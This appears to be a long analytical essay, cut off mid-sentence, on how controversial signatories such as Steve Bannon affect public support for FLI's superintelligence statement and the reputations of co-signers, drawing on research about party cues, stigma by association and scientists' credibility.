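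Democrats became more likely to oppose a policy if McCain endorsed it, and Republicans became more likely to oppose one if Obama did. Neither candidate's endorsement increased support within his own party. In another experiment, President Bush's endorsement also moved Democrats away from his position without moving Republicans towards it.

In *Polarizing Cues* (2014), his summary for the AJPS website, Nicholson mentions that Obama and McCain took the same position on these policies during the campaign. Each group of respondents read about only one candidate's position, so Democrats who read that McCain supported a policy turned against something Obama also supported. A reader who sees a headline about Bannon and never learns that Rice also signed is in much the same situation. Nicholson didn't include a group that read about both candidates, which would have been the most useful comparison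 for cross-ideological statements.

Nicholson compared named politicians with party labels and concluded that only the politicians repelled people. This suggests that the Irish version of the Associated Press story, which opened with a label instead of Bannon's and Beck's names, would have put off fewer Democratic readers. More than a decade later, however, Fuller and colleagues found negative effects from party cues. They also found, as Nicholson had not, that people's own party could persuade them. Hostility between the parties has grown since 2008, so labels may repel people more than they used to. The studies also used different baselines. Nicholson compared a candidate's endorsement with no endorsement, while Fuller and colleagues compared a party's endorsement with a nonpartisan group's. The second comparison is closer to FLI's choice, because without Bannon the statement would still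 have had FLI and the scientists behind it.

Neither study can give a reliable estimate of Bannon's effect. Obama, McCain and Bush were presidents or presidential candidates, and practically every voter had an opinion of them. Bannon is a broadcaster whom many people don't recognise, so his average effect should be smaller.

### A liberal group at Republican doors

Survey respondents risk nothing by rejecting a policy they have just read about, whereas *Educating the Least Informed* (Arceneaux and Kolodny, 2009) studied voters in two competitive races for the Pennsylvania legislature in 2006. A well-known liberal group had endorsed the Democratic candidates, and its canvassers visited its core supporters and Republicans it thought it could win over. Those Republicans treated the endorsement as a reason to vote against the candidates, so the campaign drove away voters the group might have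 won.

Arceneaux and Kolodny asked whether voters who know little about politics can use endorsements to choose as they would if they knew more. Some Republicans did, learning from the group's endorsement that a candidate was more liberal than they were and voting against that candidate. The researchers don't regard this as a failure of reasoning, since an endorsement from a disliked group can still give voters useful information.

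An endorsement helps people judge a proposal only if the endorser's general politics are a guide to it. They usually are a guide to candidates, who will vote on hundreds of issues once in office. FLI's statement concerns one issue on which people in both parties mostly agree. A Democrat who rejects it because Bannon signed it is probably making a mistake by relying on a shortcut that works well in elections.

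Disliked leaders don't always repel people. Hertz (2021) repeated an experiment by Fowler and Howell on the federal minimum wage. Respondents' preferred wage rose by 22 cents for each extra dollar a party leader supported, whether the leader was from their own party or the other one. This may be because few people have a precise minimum wage in mind, so any figure from a prominent politician gives them a starting point. Nicholson's experiment is the better comparison for FLI's sentence, because the sentence contains no such figure and readers can only accept or reject it.

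More detail about a proposal can also weaken the effect of names. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* summarises research by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London. People who received clear policy information were less likely to let party cues determine their opinions. Encouraging people to think harder made no measurable difference. This is a problem for FLI's statement, whose 30 words give readers little to judge except the names.

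### Whether a trusted name cancels a distrusted one

If a Democrat sees both Rice and Bannon on the list, the effect on their support depends on how people combine conflicting cues. *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging* (Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, 2023) provides the most relevant evidence, though it is indirect. The study tested 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some respondents also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position to the message.

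The leaders often influenced people more than the messages did, but they didn't make people less receptive to the messages. Respondents seemed to treat the leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of information and add them together. Brailey and Kelly, in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the main results and found that they held up under several additional checks.

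Suppose the effects of two endorsements add together. If Rice's name alone raises Democrats' support by 3 points and Bannon's alone lowers it by 4, both together lower it by 1. Rice's name offsets most of the loss, but Democrats still react to Bannon's as strongly as they would without hers. If, as Nicholson found, leaders repel the other party but don't persuade their own, a list with one leader from each party loses support in both, and an organiser would do better with neither leader.

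Adding up the separate effects of Rice's and Bannon's names probably underestimates public support, at least among readers who see both, because their agreement is itself informative. A Democrat who might have inferred from Bannon's name that the proposal serves Trump's camp can't easily infer this when Rice, Obama's national security adviser, is on the same list. Democrats who dislike Bannon would still dislike him, and the experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand gives no reason to think that Rice's name would reduce that dislike.

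An endorsement from a trusted source can also lose influence fairly easily if people doubt the source's motives. In *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, Robison ran three survey experiments in which some respondents received information implying that a party had taken its position because of lobbyists and donors. These respondents followed the party's endorsement significantly less than others did. An organiser who counts on a trusted signatory to offset a distrusted one therefore needs the audience to believe that the trusted one is sincere.

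*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment from December 2025 and January 2026 in which Americans discussed economic policy with a chatbot. Some participants first read a warning that the chatbot's training data might have given it a progressive or conservative slant. The warning made the chatbot less persuasive, so suspected bias can weaken an argument even when the source isn't a person. This is only indirect evidence about disliked signatories, because the discussions were about economics and involved a single source.

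*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey in Germany and the US, found that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats favoured moderation of AI systems more than supporters of other parties did. The researchers call this pattern consistent with party cues, but it's also consistent with people choosing parties that already share their values. A survey without an experiment can't separate the two explanations.

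The most relevant study of AI policy is Toscano and Stone's *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a group that has campaigned against federal limits on state AI laws. Respondents read quotations about AI from prominent people, without the speakers' names to avoid biasing the answers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI builders to cultivate moral discernment, 44% with a passage by the Republican senator Josh Hawley describing AI as working against "the working man", and 35% with one by David Sacks on removing red tape.

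If Toscano and Stone had shown the names to a random half of the sample, they could have measured how many Democrats stop agreeing with Hawley's words when they learn who said them. They instead randomly varied the party and AI policy of a hypothetical congressional candidate and asked respondents whether the policy would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Trump voters strongly favoured Republican candidates who would hold AI companies liable for harm to children, and Harris voters strongly favoured Democratic candidates who would do the same. These results are evidence of how a position on AI affects support for a politician, but FLI needs to know whether a signatory's name changes support for the position.

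### An invented audience

Even if researchers knew how each camp reacts, the average could be misleading. Suppose that 80% of everyone in an audience supports a statement. Bannon's admirers make up 30% of the audience, his opponents 35%, and people with weak or mixed views of him the other 35%. After they learn that he signed, support rises by 6 points among admirers and falls by 4 among opponents and by 1 among the rest. (These numbers are invented, and probably on the large side for one name on a long list.) The average change is

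$$0.30 \times 6 + 0.35 \times (-4) + 0.35 \times (-1) = +0.05$$

Support was equal in both camps but is now 86% among admirers and 76% among opponents. A poll of the whole audience would show no effect, because the average hasn't changed. The ten-point gap would still be a setback for an organiser who wanted to keep the issue out of party politics.

The calculation also assumes that everyone hears about the signature. Suppose instead that the news reaches 20% of admirers, 40% of opponents and 20% of the rest, perhaps because outlets that opponents read put his name in their headlines. The change in each group shrinks in proportion, and the average becomes

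$$0.30 \times 0.20 \times 6 + 0.35 \times 0.40 \times (-4) + 0.35 \times 0.20 \times (-1) = -0.27$$

The average effect is now negative because the news reached more of the people who dislike Bannon, even though nobody's reaction to him has changed. With the other two groups unchanged, the news would have to reach 35% of his admirers for the average effect to return to zero.

| Share of admirers, opponents and others who hear | Change among admirers | Change among opponents | Average change | Gap that opens between the two camps |
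|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 100% | +6.0 | −4.0 | +0.05 | 10.0 |
| 20%, 40%, 20% | +1.2 | −1.6 | −0.27 | 2.8 |
| 50%, 40%, 20% | +3.0 | −1.6 | +0.27 | 4.6 |

In the last row, Bannon promotes the statement on his own show and half of his admirers hear about it. The average turns positive, but the gap between the camps is wider than in the row above. A controversial signatory who says nothing after signing may be the worst case for an organiser, because opponents will learn of the signature from the press while many of the signatory's followers won't hear of it.

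### What the organiser's polls measured

FLI published a national poll alongside the October 2025 statement. According to Hardin, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence shouldn't be developed until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Transformer reported that this figure combined 30% who thought superhuman AI should never be developed and 34% who thought it should be developed only after confirmation that it can be made safe and controlled. So almost half of the 64% wanted something stricter than the statement, which allows the prohibition to end.

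Max Tegmark summarized the results as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone as an opponent of the race except the 5% who supported the status quo of unregulated development. But 73% supported robust regulation, which appears to leave about 22% who chose neither. The 64% is a much better measure of support for the statement.

Both that poll and a later one asked about principles, and respondents to either could hardly have been reacting to news about the signatories. FLI released the first poll on the same day as the names. In the later poll, in February 2026, the firm Tavern Research tested ideas from the coming Pro-Human AI Declaration and found support of between 69 and 80%. FLI announced the declaration's endorsers only in March, after a secret meeting in New Orleans. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that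 led to the AI political resistance* (2026) reports that the 90 or so guests didn't know who else was invited until they entered the room.

These polls are therefore decent evidence that the ideas were popular before the public had heard who backed them, but they can't show how the names affected support. Mentioning Bannon in the questions wouldn't have been enough to measure his effect, because that requires comparing people who see his name with similar people who don't.

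One question in AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, has this limitation. AIPI, a think tank that polls Americans about AI, asked about a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and named its sponsors, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons. Support was 68% among Democrats, 70% among Republicans and 69% among independents. The bipartisan sponsorship may not explain these even results, because the same survey found similarly even support on a question that named no one. In that question, 84% of Democrats, 83% of Republicans and 79% of independents agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it.

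With support already this high, a signatory's name can do little to raise it. Bannon could win over at most the 17% of Republicans who don't already support this principle, and could in theory lose the 84% of Democrats who do. He has more Republicans to win over on stricter proposals. When AIPI asked about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than existing ones, respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety measures to the ban by 66% to 21%. Only 18% of Republicans chose the ban over safety measures.

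Support for the ban thus differed by 42 points depending on the alternative, far more than any signatory is likely to contribute. This effect also means that polls from before and after a launch cannot simply be compared. The rise from 64% in FLI's October poll to 82% in AIPI's June survey is not evidence that the coalition persuaded anyone, because the questions differed and there was a lot of other AI news in between.

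An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would show the same statement to four random groups: without names, with Rice's name, with Bannon's, and with both. If $S$ is the level of support in each group, then

$$I = S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{Rice}} - S_{\text{Bannon}} + S_{\text{none}}$$

measures whether the names do better together than separately. If $I$ is zero, people simply add the two cues, as they seem to do with leaders and arguments. A positive value among Democrats would mean that Rice's presence softens their reaction to Bannon.

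The main obstacle is sample size. A comparison of just two versions needs about 1,700 of Bannon's opponents per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in their support from 80% to 76%. If opponents make up 35% of the public, the survey would need about 9,600 people, almost ten times as many as AIPI's. Detecting a value of $I$ of the same size would take about four times as many people as the two-version comparison.

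## How one signatory's reputation reaches the others

A reader who supports the Statement on Superintelligence may still think less of Geoffrey Hinton for appearing on a list with Steve Bannon. This is stigma by association, in which people judge someone more harshly only because of a visible link to a person they dislike. It can be automatic, when dislike of Bannon carries over to anyone listed with him, or it can be an inference about what sort of person would agree to sign with Bannon. Hinton's scientific record might protect him against the inference without stopping the automatic reaction.

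### An automatic reaction

The best-known evidence for the automatic kind concerns body weight. In *The Weight of Obesity in Evaluating Others*, Hebl and Mannix (2003) asked people to rate a male job applicant who was sitting next to a woman. According to Zitek's *Bias Against Associates of the Obese*, the woman was either obese or of average weight, and either the applicant's girlfriend or a stranger waiting for another experiment. Participants rated the man more negatively when he sat beside the obese woman, even when she was a stranger. In a second experiment, Hebl and Mannix looked for conditions that would weaken the effect and found none. It didn't depend on how close the two people seemed, on the participants' gender or attitudes to fat people, or on whether participants had received positive information about the woman.

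Reeder and Pryor (2008), in *Dual Psychological Processes Underlying Public Stigma and the Implications for Reducing Stigma*, say their laboratory has replicated and extended Hebl and Mannix's result. They cropped family photographs from public websites so that the same man appeared beside either a thin woman or an obese one. Participants found him less attractive beside the obese woman, especially if they had scored high on a test of automatic prejudice against fat people. Their openly stated opinions mattered less. In 2012, Pryor and Reeder published further experiments with Andrew Monroe, which later researchers cite alongside Hebl and Mannix as evidence that mere proximity can be enough to spread stigma.

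*Implicit Bias Predicts Liking of Ingroup Members Who Are Comfortable With Intergroup Interaction* (Jacoby-Senghor, Sinclair and Smith, 2019) gives a reason to doubt that proximity alone is enough to damage someone's reputation. If it were, signing a statement alongside a controversial figure would be risky, since a signatory list shows little else. In the first experiment, 155 white Americans watched silent clips of white students talking to a black or white stranger. If only proximity mattered, viewers with more automatic bias against black people should have liked the students less whenever their partner was black. That pattern appeared when the students seemed comfortable with their partner, but not in the same way when they seemed uncomfortable. A second experiment, in which the researchers told viewers what the students were feeling, pointed in the same direction. Viewers were apparently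 judging whether the student was at ease with someone the viewers themselves weren't at ease with.

Readers can't tell how Hinton feels about Bannon from seeing their names near each other on a web page. If Jacoby-Senghor and colleagues are right, two people should affect each other's reputations more by appearing on stage together than by appearing on the same list of signatories.

Time to think can also reduce spillover. Reeder and Pryor describe an experiment in which participants read about a little girl who had caught HIV from a blood transfusion. They responded to her more positively after a 15-second delay than immediately, presumably because they had considered that she wasn't to blame. Reactions to a drug user were equally negative at both times. Similarly, readers who reflect have reason to revise any bad feeling about Hinton, who had no part in Bannon's fraud, but little reason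 to revise their opinion of Bannon.

People may resist guilt by association only temporarily. Ranganath found in *Guilt-by-association* that people could at first avoid judging one member of a group by what they knew about another, but that several days later this knowledge had influenced their stated opinions. They may have remembered the association but forgotten why they had rejected it.

Reputation can spread between two people who have no direct link. Walther (2002), in *Guilty by Mere Association*, paired a neutral person with a disliked one, and found that participants also came to dislike others whom they already associated with the neutral person. Molet, Stagner and colleagues (2012), in *Guilt by association and honor by association*, showed that participants may treat two people alike just because each has appeared with the same event. Some of the dislike of Bannon could therefore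 spread to FLI, and then to a scientist who had signed only FLI's earlier letters. Good impressions can spread in the same way, so Bannon could gain a little from the laureates.

These effects are probably small for Hinton, at least among people who know who he is, because the experiments mostly used strangers about whom participants knew little else. The statement also had dozens of prominent signatories, and most readers saw only a few of the names. A reader who didn't notice that the Nobel-winning astrophysicist John C. Mather signed can't associate him with Bannon. An automatic reaction is most likely to hurt the people whom headlines paired with Bannon, such as Prince Harry and Steve Wozniak.

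One reason Bannon could do more harm by association than the people in these experiments is that few observers see any need to suppress a dislike of him, whereas many try to suppress a bad feeling about someone's race or weight. Hernandez, Avery and colleagues, in *The Role of Proximal Social Contexts* (2016), found in a large field study that leaders tended to get lower performance ratings when more of their followers were black. In three further experiments, the effect seemed limited to observers who had little motivation, whether from conscience or social pressure, to control their prejudice.

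### What a signature implies

The economist Glenn Loury, in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994), gave a classic account of the inference. He wanted to explain why people avoid saying things they believe, even when no law stops them. His argument starts from two assumptions about a community, such as a political movement or a university:

- The members most faithful to its values are usually also the ones who most want to stay in good standing.
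- The community shuts out people who speak in ways that offend those values.

Someone who says something that offends a community is less likely than average to share its values, because a faithful member would have more to lose by saying it. Listeners who draw this conclusion can be wrong about an individual but right on average. Faithful members expect to be judged this way, so they keep quiet. People who don't share the values then make up more of those who speak, which makes the inference more accurate and speaking even riskier.

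Loury's example is the campaign in the 1980s for American universities to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. Some liberal university presidents doubted that this was wise. But the most visible proponent of the argument that sanctions would hurt black South Africans was the apartheid government, and a president who resisted looked indifferent to racism. Presidents who cared about being good liberals therefore tended to give in early. The ones who still resisted were increasingly people with little commitment to progressive causes, so resistance became a fairly good sign of lacking it. (Loury names several prominent liberals who resisted anyway.)

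An example with invented numbers applies this to Bannon. In a left-leaning faculty of 100 academics, 90 share the faculty's political values. Thirty percent of those 90, and thirty percent of the other 10, support a statement that Bannon has signed. The table shows what happens if colleagues begin to treat a signature as suspicious and the academics who share the faculty's values gradually stop signing.

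| Stage | Faithful members who sign | Others who sign | Chance that a signatory doesn't share the faculty's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody worries about Bannon | 27 | 3 | 10% |
| A few colleagues disapprove | 18 | 3 | 14% |
| Disapproval is common | 9 | 3 | 25% |
| Only the stubborn sign | 3 | 3 | 50% |

Nobody in the table changes their values or their opinion of superintelligence. In the top row, a signature is no evidence about a person's politics, because 10% of signatories don't share the faculty's prevailing values, the same proportion as in the whole faculty. In the bottom row, a signature is strong evidence, only because 24 people no longer sign.

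The top row describes the actual statement much better. Loury's process works most easily when a view is already more common among distrusted people than among trusted ones, and caution about superintelligence isn't such a view. AIPI's June survey found it about equally common among Democrats and Republicans, so agreeing with Bannon about this is almost no evidence of agreeing with him about anything else.

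Signing next to him could still show a willingness to do so, depending on what the signatory knew. A scientist who signed before the launch may not have known which broadcasters would join, but anyone who signed afterwards could have found out from the headlines.

A progressive who signs also appears alongside Susan Rice, Mary Robinson and Yoshua Bengio, whose values other progressives have little reason to doubt. Their presence gives the other signatories some protection from the suspicion that a mixed list creates. If these trusted signatories began to withdraw, each departure would make those who remained more suspect.

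### Whether a long record helps

Loury's examples suggest that decades of respected work settle a complaint about a person only if the complaint is about their hidden values.

Richard Nixon had such a strong record of anti-communism that he could change American policy towards communist China without seeming soft on communism. Loury calls this "natural cover". Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament, was a fierce anti-Nazi and a strong supporter of Israel, but he had to resign over a speech he gave in 1988 on the fiftieth anniversary of Kristallnacht, the Nazi pogrom against German Jews. In it he vividly described how ordinary Germans had admired Hitler and held Jews in contempt. According to Loury, nobody accused Jenninger of antisemitism. One analyst whom Loury cites thought Jenninger had trusted his reputation so much that he didn't bother to distance himself from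 the opinions he was describing.

Loury admits that his theory doesn't exactly fit Jenninger's case, since the audience already knew what Jenninger believed. He suggests that some people may have wanted to punish Jenninger to keep real neo-Nazis from feeling freer to speak. Their objection would have been to the speech's consequences, so Jenninger couldn't have answered it by pointing to his record of good intentions.

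The same distinction applies to Hinton. His career makes it implausible that he signed out of sympathy with Bannon, but a critic could still say that signing alongside Nobel laureates makes Bannon look respectable.

Loury is also pessimistic about disclaimers. He says listeners now mainly take "some of my best friends are" as a sign that a bigoted remark is coming. In a later essay, *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, he writes that someone who speaks unguardedly "risks not only being refuted but being classified". A scientist who announced that he disagreed with Bannon about everything else might only draw attention to the link. Loury's view is probably too pessimistic for the AI statement, because most people would easily believe such a disclaimer from Hinton.

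### What political engagement costs scientists

Studies of scientists who enter politics are closer to Hinton's situation than studies that use photographs of strangers. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, studied how much trust the journal *Nature* lost by endorsing Joe Biden in 2020. In the summer of 2021, he showed about half of 4,260 Americans a summary of the endorsement, while the others read about the journal's new visual design.

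Among Trump supporters, news of the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63, both large effects. When Zhang offered articles about vaccines and new COVID variants, 37% of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for *Nature*'s, compared with about 23% of those who knew of the endorsement. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly at most, and there was little sign that anyone changed their mind about the candidates.

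Some of the damage may have reached scientists who had nothing to do with the endorsement. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general fell by 0.13 standard deviations for knowledge and 0.16 for impartiality, between a seventh and a quarter of the fall for *Nature*. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19"* and confirmed the harm to the journal, but found weaker evidence of harm to scientists generally. If AI scientists are similar, any reputational damage should fall mostly on those who signed, and little should reach colleagues who didn't.

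Zhang also found that Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely reacted two to three times as strongly as those who were sure it had happened. Surprise can make an endorsement more persuasive, but here it increased the harm to the endorser. The readers most impressed to see a scientist and Bannon agree could also include those most put off by it.

Even so, Hinton should expect a much smaller loss of trust than Zhang found. *Nature* took one party's side in a presidential election, whereas Hinton supported a sentence that both Bannon and Rice had signed, without endorsing either of them. Experiments with invented academic profiles have found that people trust politically neutral scientists most, and trust scientists less as their posts become more partisan in either direction. People are unlikely to see a list that includes both Rice and Bannon as partisan.

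An experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues, published in 2017, is a better match for the act of signing. The researchers showed more than 1,200 American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post by him, according to a co-author's article in The Conversation. Eos reported that the posts covered six levels of advocacy. ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* reported that five of the six did not harm his credibility or that of his colleagues. The exception was a call to build more nuclear power plants.

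Activism seems to damage a scientist's reputation more than advocacy does. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), 491 Americans compared a scientist who attended rallies with one who gave public lectures. They thought the activist was slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. In a second study with 636 people, a scientist who engaged in civil disobedience also lowered trust in the whole research field. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025), a survey of 2,856 people, found no evidence that joining a protest hurt a scientist's credibility more than endorsing it did. But Thürmer and colleagues point out that the survey included no comparison with a scientist who stayed out of activism altogether.

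Signing a statement is closer to Dr Wilson's Facebook posts than to civil disobedience, so the signature alone probably did little harm to the AI scientists' reputations. However, none of these experiments gave the scientist a controversial ally or included the argument that normally surrounds such a statement. *Controversy matters* (Beall et al., 2017) acknowledges the second omission in its own experiment, in which participants read an extract from an opinion article but no reply to it. A critic who keeps mentioning Bannon could make the link to him much more damaging than the list of signatories alone does.

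### From a shared list to shared money

Ties differ in how much they show about whether two people associate willingly, and in how much they help the disliked person. Of the ties between Bannon, FLI and his allies on AI, a shared list is the weakest on both counts. Joint drafting is stronger, a shared stage is stronger still, and money is the strongest. This ranking is a judgement, since no experiment appears to have compared all four.

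People who draft a statement together have to negotiate, and each becomes partly responsible for what the others put in, whereas people who only sign it may never meet. Drafting therefore links the participants who wrote the Pro-Human AI Declaration over several workshops, but not those who only added their names in March 2026. Few outsiders see the drafting, though, so it probably affects fewer people's opinions than a joint appearance on stage.

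When two people share a stage, the audience sees how they treat each other, and the guest gets attention. In March 2025 Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, invited Bannon onto his podcast. Andy Beshear, the Democratic governor of Kentucky, was open to hearing different views but thought nobody should give Bannon a platform. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman who had broken with Trump, was angrier, and complained that Newsom was building up a man whom others had sacrificed careers to oppose. They objected mainly to the attention Newsom had given Bannon, and Newsom's long record as a Democrat didn't answer that objection. The episode doesn't seem to have ruined Newsom, since by late 2025 he was among the leaders in polls of Democrats about the 2028 presidential nomination.

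Bernie Sanders met the same objection after the Washington assembly in September 2026. The World Socialist Web Site's *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026) accuses him and the union leaders Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten of "politically legitimizing the fascist right" by sharing a platform with Bannon. It notes that the programme placed Sanders and Bannon back to back, and that Max Tegmark introduced them in nearly identical language. The site is well to Sanders's left and had other reasons to attack him, so the article is weak evidence that ordinary progressives minded. But it does show that the staging of an event gives critics material that a list of signatories doesn't.

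Money is the clearest sign of approval because it helps the recipient do more of what they already do. Hudson, Moura and Jarvis studied an American university that sold the naming rights to its football stadium to a company that runs for-profit prisons. Once people learned of the deal, it increased the stigma attached to both the university and the company, instead of giving the company the university's respectability.

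FLI has experienced this itself. In January 2023 the Swedish magazine *Expo* reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right Swedish online newspaper. Tegmark said that FLI learned of the newspaper's positions only during its checks, a few months after the initial offer, and immediately revoked the grant. If so, FLI's mistake was making the offer before finishing the checks, which is embarrassing but very different from choosing to fund the far right.

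The story has nevertheless lasted. More than three years later, World Socialist Web Site brought up the offer in its article on the assembly, in a sentence that omits the withdrawal. The story also spread beyond FLI from the start, since *Expo* and *Vice* both named Elon Musk, an early donor, in their headlines. Bannon's presence on FLI's lists could make the old story more damaging. A reader who would excuse one link to the far right as carelessness might see two as a pattern, even though FLI sought Bannon's support openly and as part of a mixed coalition.

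Experiments on organisations suggest that misconduct by a senior member casts more suspicion on colleagues than misconduct by a junior one. FLI has the senior position on its own lists because it wrote the text and chose whom to invite. For a scientist considering whether to sign, a scandal at FLI should therefore be more worrying than an unpleasant co-signatory. But the *Nya Dagbladet* story evidently didn't deter Bengio, Wozniak and Yuval Noah Harari, who were among the prominent people who signed FLI's letter calling for a pause in AI development two months after *Expo*'s report.

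### Refusals and withdrawals

No prominent signatory appears to have withdrawn from the October 2025 statement because of Bannon or Glenn Beck. No prominent person appears to have cited either man as a reason for refusing to sign, or to have published a detailed defence of signing beside them. Stuart Russell explained his signature, but he discussed the proposal's meaning, not its other supporters.

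The absence of public withdrawals is some evidence that the reputational harm was small. If each of 30 prominent signatories had independently had a 10% chance of publicly withdrawing, the chance of no withdrawals would have been only about 4%. With a 2% chance each, it would have been about 55%. But withdrawing creates a new story about Bannon and the person leaving, so a signatory with regrets might prefer to say nothing and avoid the next statement.

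Rice and Bengio, who had signed an earlier statement alongside Bannon, both endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026. By then they almost certainly knew of his involvement. If signing beside him had seriously damaged their standing with people they cared about, they probably would have stayed away.

Quiet refusals are much harder to rule out. Someone who refused FLI's invitation because of Bannon would have little reason to announce it, and FLI would have even less. Dan Hendrycks claimed that groups privately agreed with the later statement against Anthropic but feared for their relationships and funding, which suggests that some people do decline without saying so. However, those groups were reportedly worried about offending Anthropic's friends rather than about the other signatories.

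There is no good evidence that any scientist suffered for signing alongside Bannon. No published survey seems to have compared trust in Hinton or Bengio between people who knew Bannon had signed and people who didn't, so a small loss of trust could easily have gone unnoticed. A lost post or a public break with colleagues would have been more visible, and no such case has come to light. The criticism on record is instead directed at Newsom, Sanders and the union leaders, who appeared with Bannon, and at FLI, which offered money to a far-right newspaper's foundation.

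## How opponents use the signatory list

Opponents of a proposal have an interest in pointing out a controversial signatory whom readers might otherwise miss. They usually pick one signatory or funder, claim that this person's involvement reveals the proposal's real purpose, and press everyone else involved to disown them. Anyone who responds then has to discuss that person instead of the proposal's merits.

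Some of these attacks are fair. A law's supporters may plan to use it in ways they don't advertise, and a funder may profit from it. Readers can test an objection by imagining the same proposal without the disputed name. If the objection still applies, it is an objection to the proposal and deserves to be answered as one.

### Criticism from the left

The harshest criticism of Bannon's part in the September 2026 assembly came from the World Socialist Web Site. Its writer Joseph Kishore accused Sanders and the union leaders of legitimising the far right, and claimed the event was meant to "disorient and demobilize" opposition to Trump and the political establishment. The list of speakers is weak evidence of that aim, especially since Sanders attacked Trump from the stage.

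Kishore objected to several speakers besides Bannon, including Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally that preceded the Capitol riot, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. He also complained that speakers had denounced oligarchs at an event whose organiser, FLI, takes oligarchs' money. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it about $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021. The criticism is awkward for FLI, but a donation from 2015 is poor evidence that Musk controls a campaign against superintelligence, given that his own company is racing to build advanced AI.

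The independent newsletter Spitfire News made a better argument in March 2026, about a cross-party campaign group called Humans First. It said that bills to regulate technology companies need Democratic votes, but Trump's administration would enforce any federal law, and governors such as Ron DeSantis of Florida could enforce state ones. Its example was the Kids Online Safety Act, whose Republican co-sponsor, Blackburn, had strongly hinted that she wanted it to limit what children could read about transgender people. Spitfire News also warned that rules to protect children from chatbots could force every adult to upload identity documents. Nearly everyone at the meeting it described raised a hand when asked whether mass surveillance worried them.

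This objection would still apply if Bannon had never signed anything, because Trump's officials would enforce a federal AI law no matter who had supported it. It applies especially to FLI's statement, which doesn't specify who would impose the prohibition. However, a ban on developing superintelligence would give officials less scope to control what people read than a child-safety law would. The bigger risk is probably that the administration would enforce the ban less strictly against companies it likes.

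Criticism of the assembly from closer to the political centre is hard to find. Curi's report for Axios, for example, quoted nobody who objected to the pairing. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, spoke at the event. Elizabeth Warren, another Democratic senator, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, as Stan reported, so Bannon's support for tougher rules evidently didn't deter her.

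Gavin Newsom's podcast with Bannon drew more mainstream criticism than Bannon's appearance at the assembly, possibly because the podcast was a long conversation with him, while the assembly had many speakers and focused on a single issue.

### Humans First

The best-documented attack of this kind came from the right and concerned the AI safety movement's money. Humans First began as a project of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the nonprofit that later published the statement against Anthropic. The fullest account of its origins is Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Transformer has an interest in the story because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is a foundation at the centre of the charges, although several details it reports are awkward for CAIS.

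Joe Allen was already summarizing his views as "Humans First" in May 2025, when he worked for Bannon's *War Room*. That year he met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run CAIS, and he says they began discussing a new group in the summer. Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California in January 2026, and CAIS gave it a startup loan.

The group was supposed to be nonpartisan, with progressive and conservative wings. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, led the progressives. CAIS staff asked for recommendations for the conservative wing and were pointed to Kremer, a veteran of the Tea Party, the populist conservative movement that emerged in 2009. She had founded several groups supporting Trump and was a leading denier of his 2020 defeat.

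Humans First held nine town halls in the first weeks of March, starting in Florida. Close to 75 people came to one in a Manhattan church, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Even there, the mixing of left and right had limits. Spitfire News reported that all three organisers who spoke had left-wing backgrounds, while Allen sat in a back corner. In Florida, Kremer and a local Republican official had been among the tour's public faces.

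Half an hour into the New York meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, shared an essay on X about the group and called it "a censorship power play". The post got more than 21 million views, and Musk shared it the next morning, calling the essay "troubling".

Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer, wrote the essay, and a version of it appears in The Dossier as *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. "Astroturf" means a fake grassroots campaign, and "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence and reason to do the most good and many of whose members consider AI safety a priority. Schachtel argued that the movement couldn't reach conservatives directly because its donors were Bay Area progressives, so it had built a group that looked populist. He pointed out that CAIS had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin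 Moskovitz funds.

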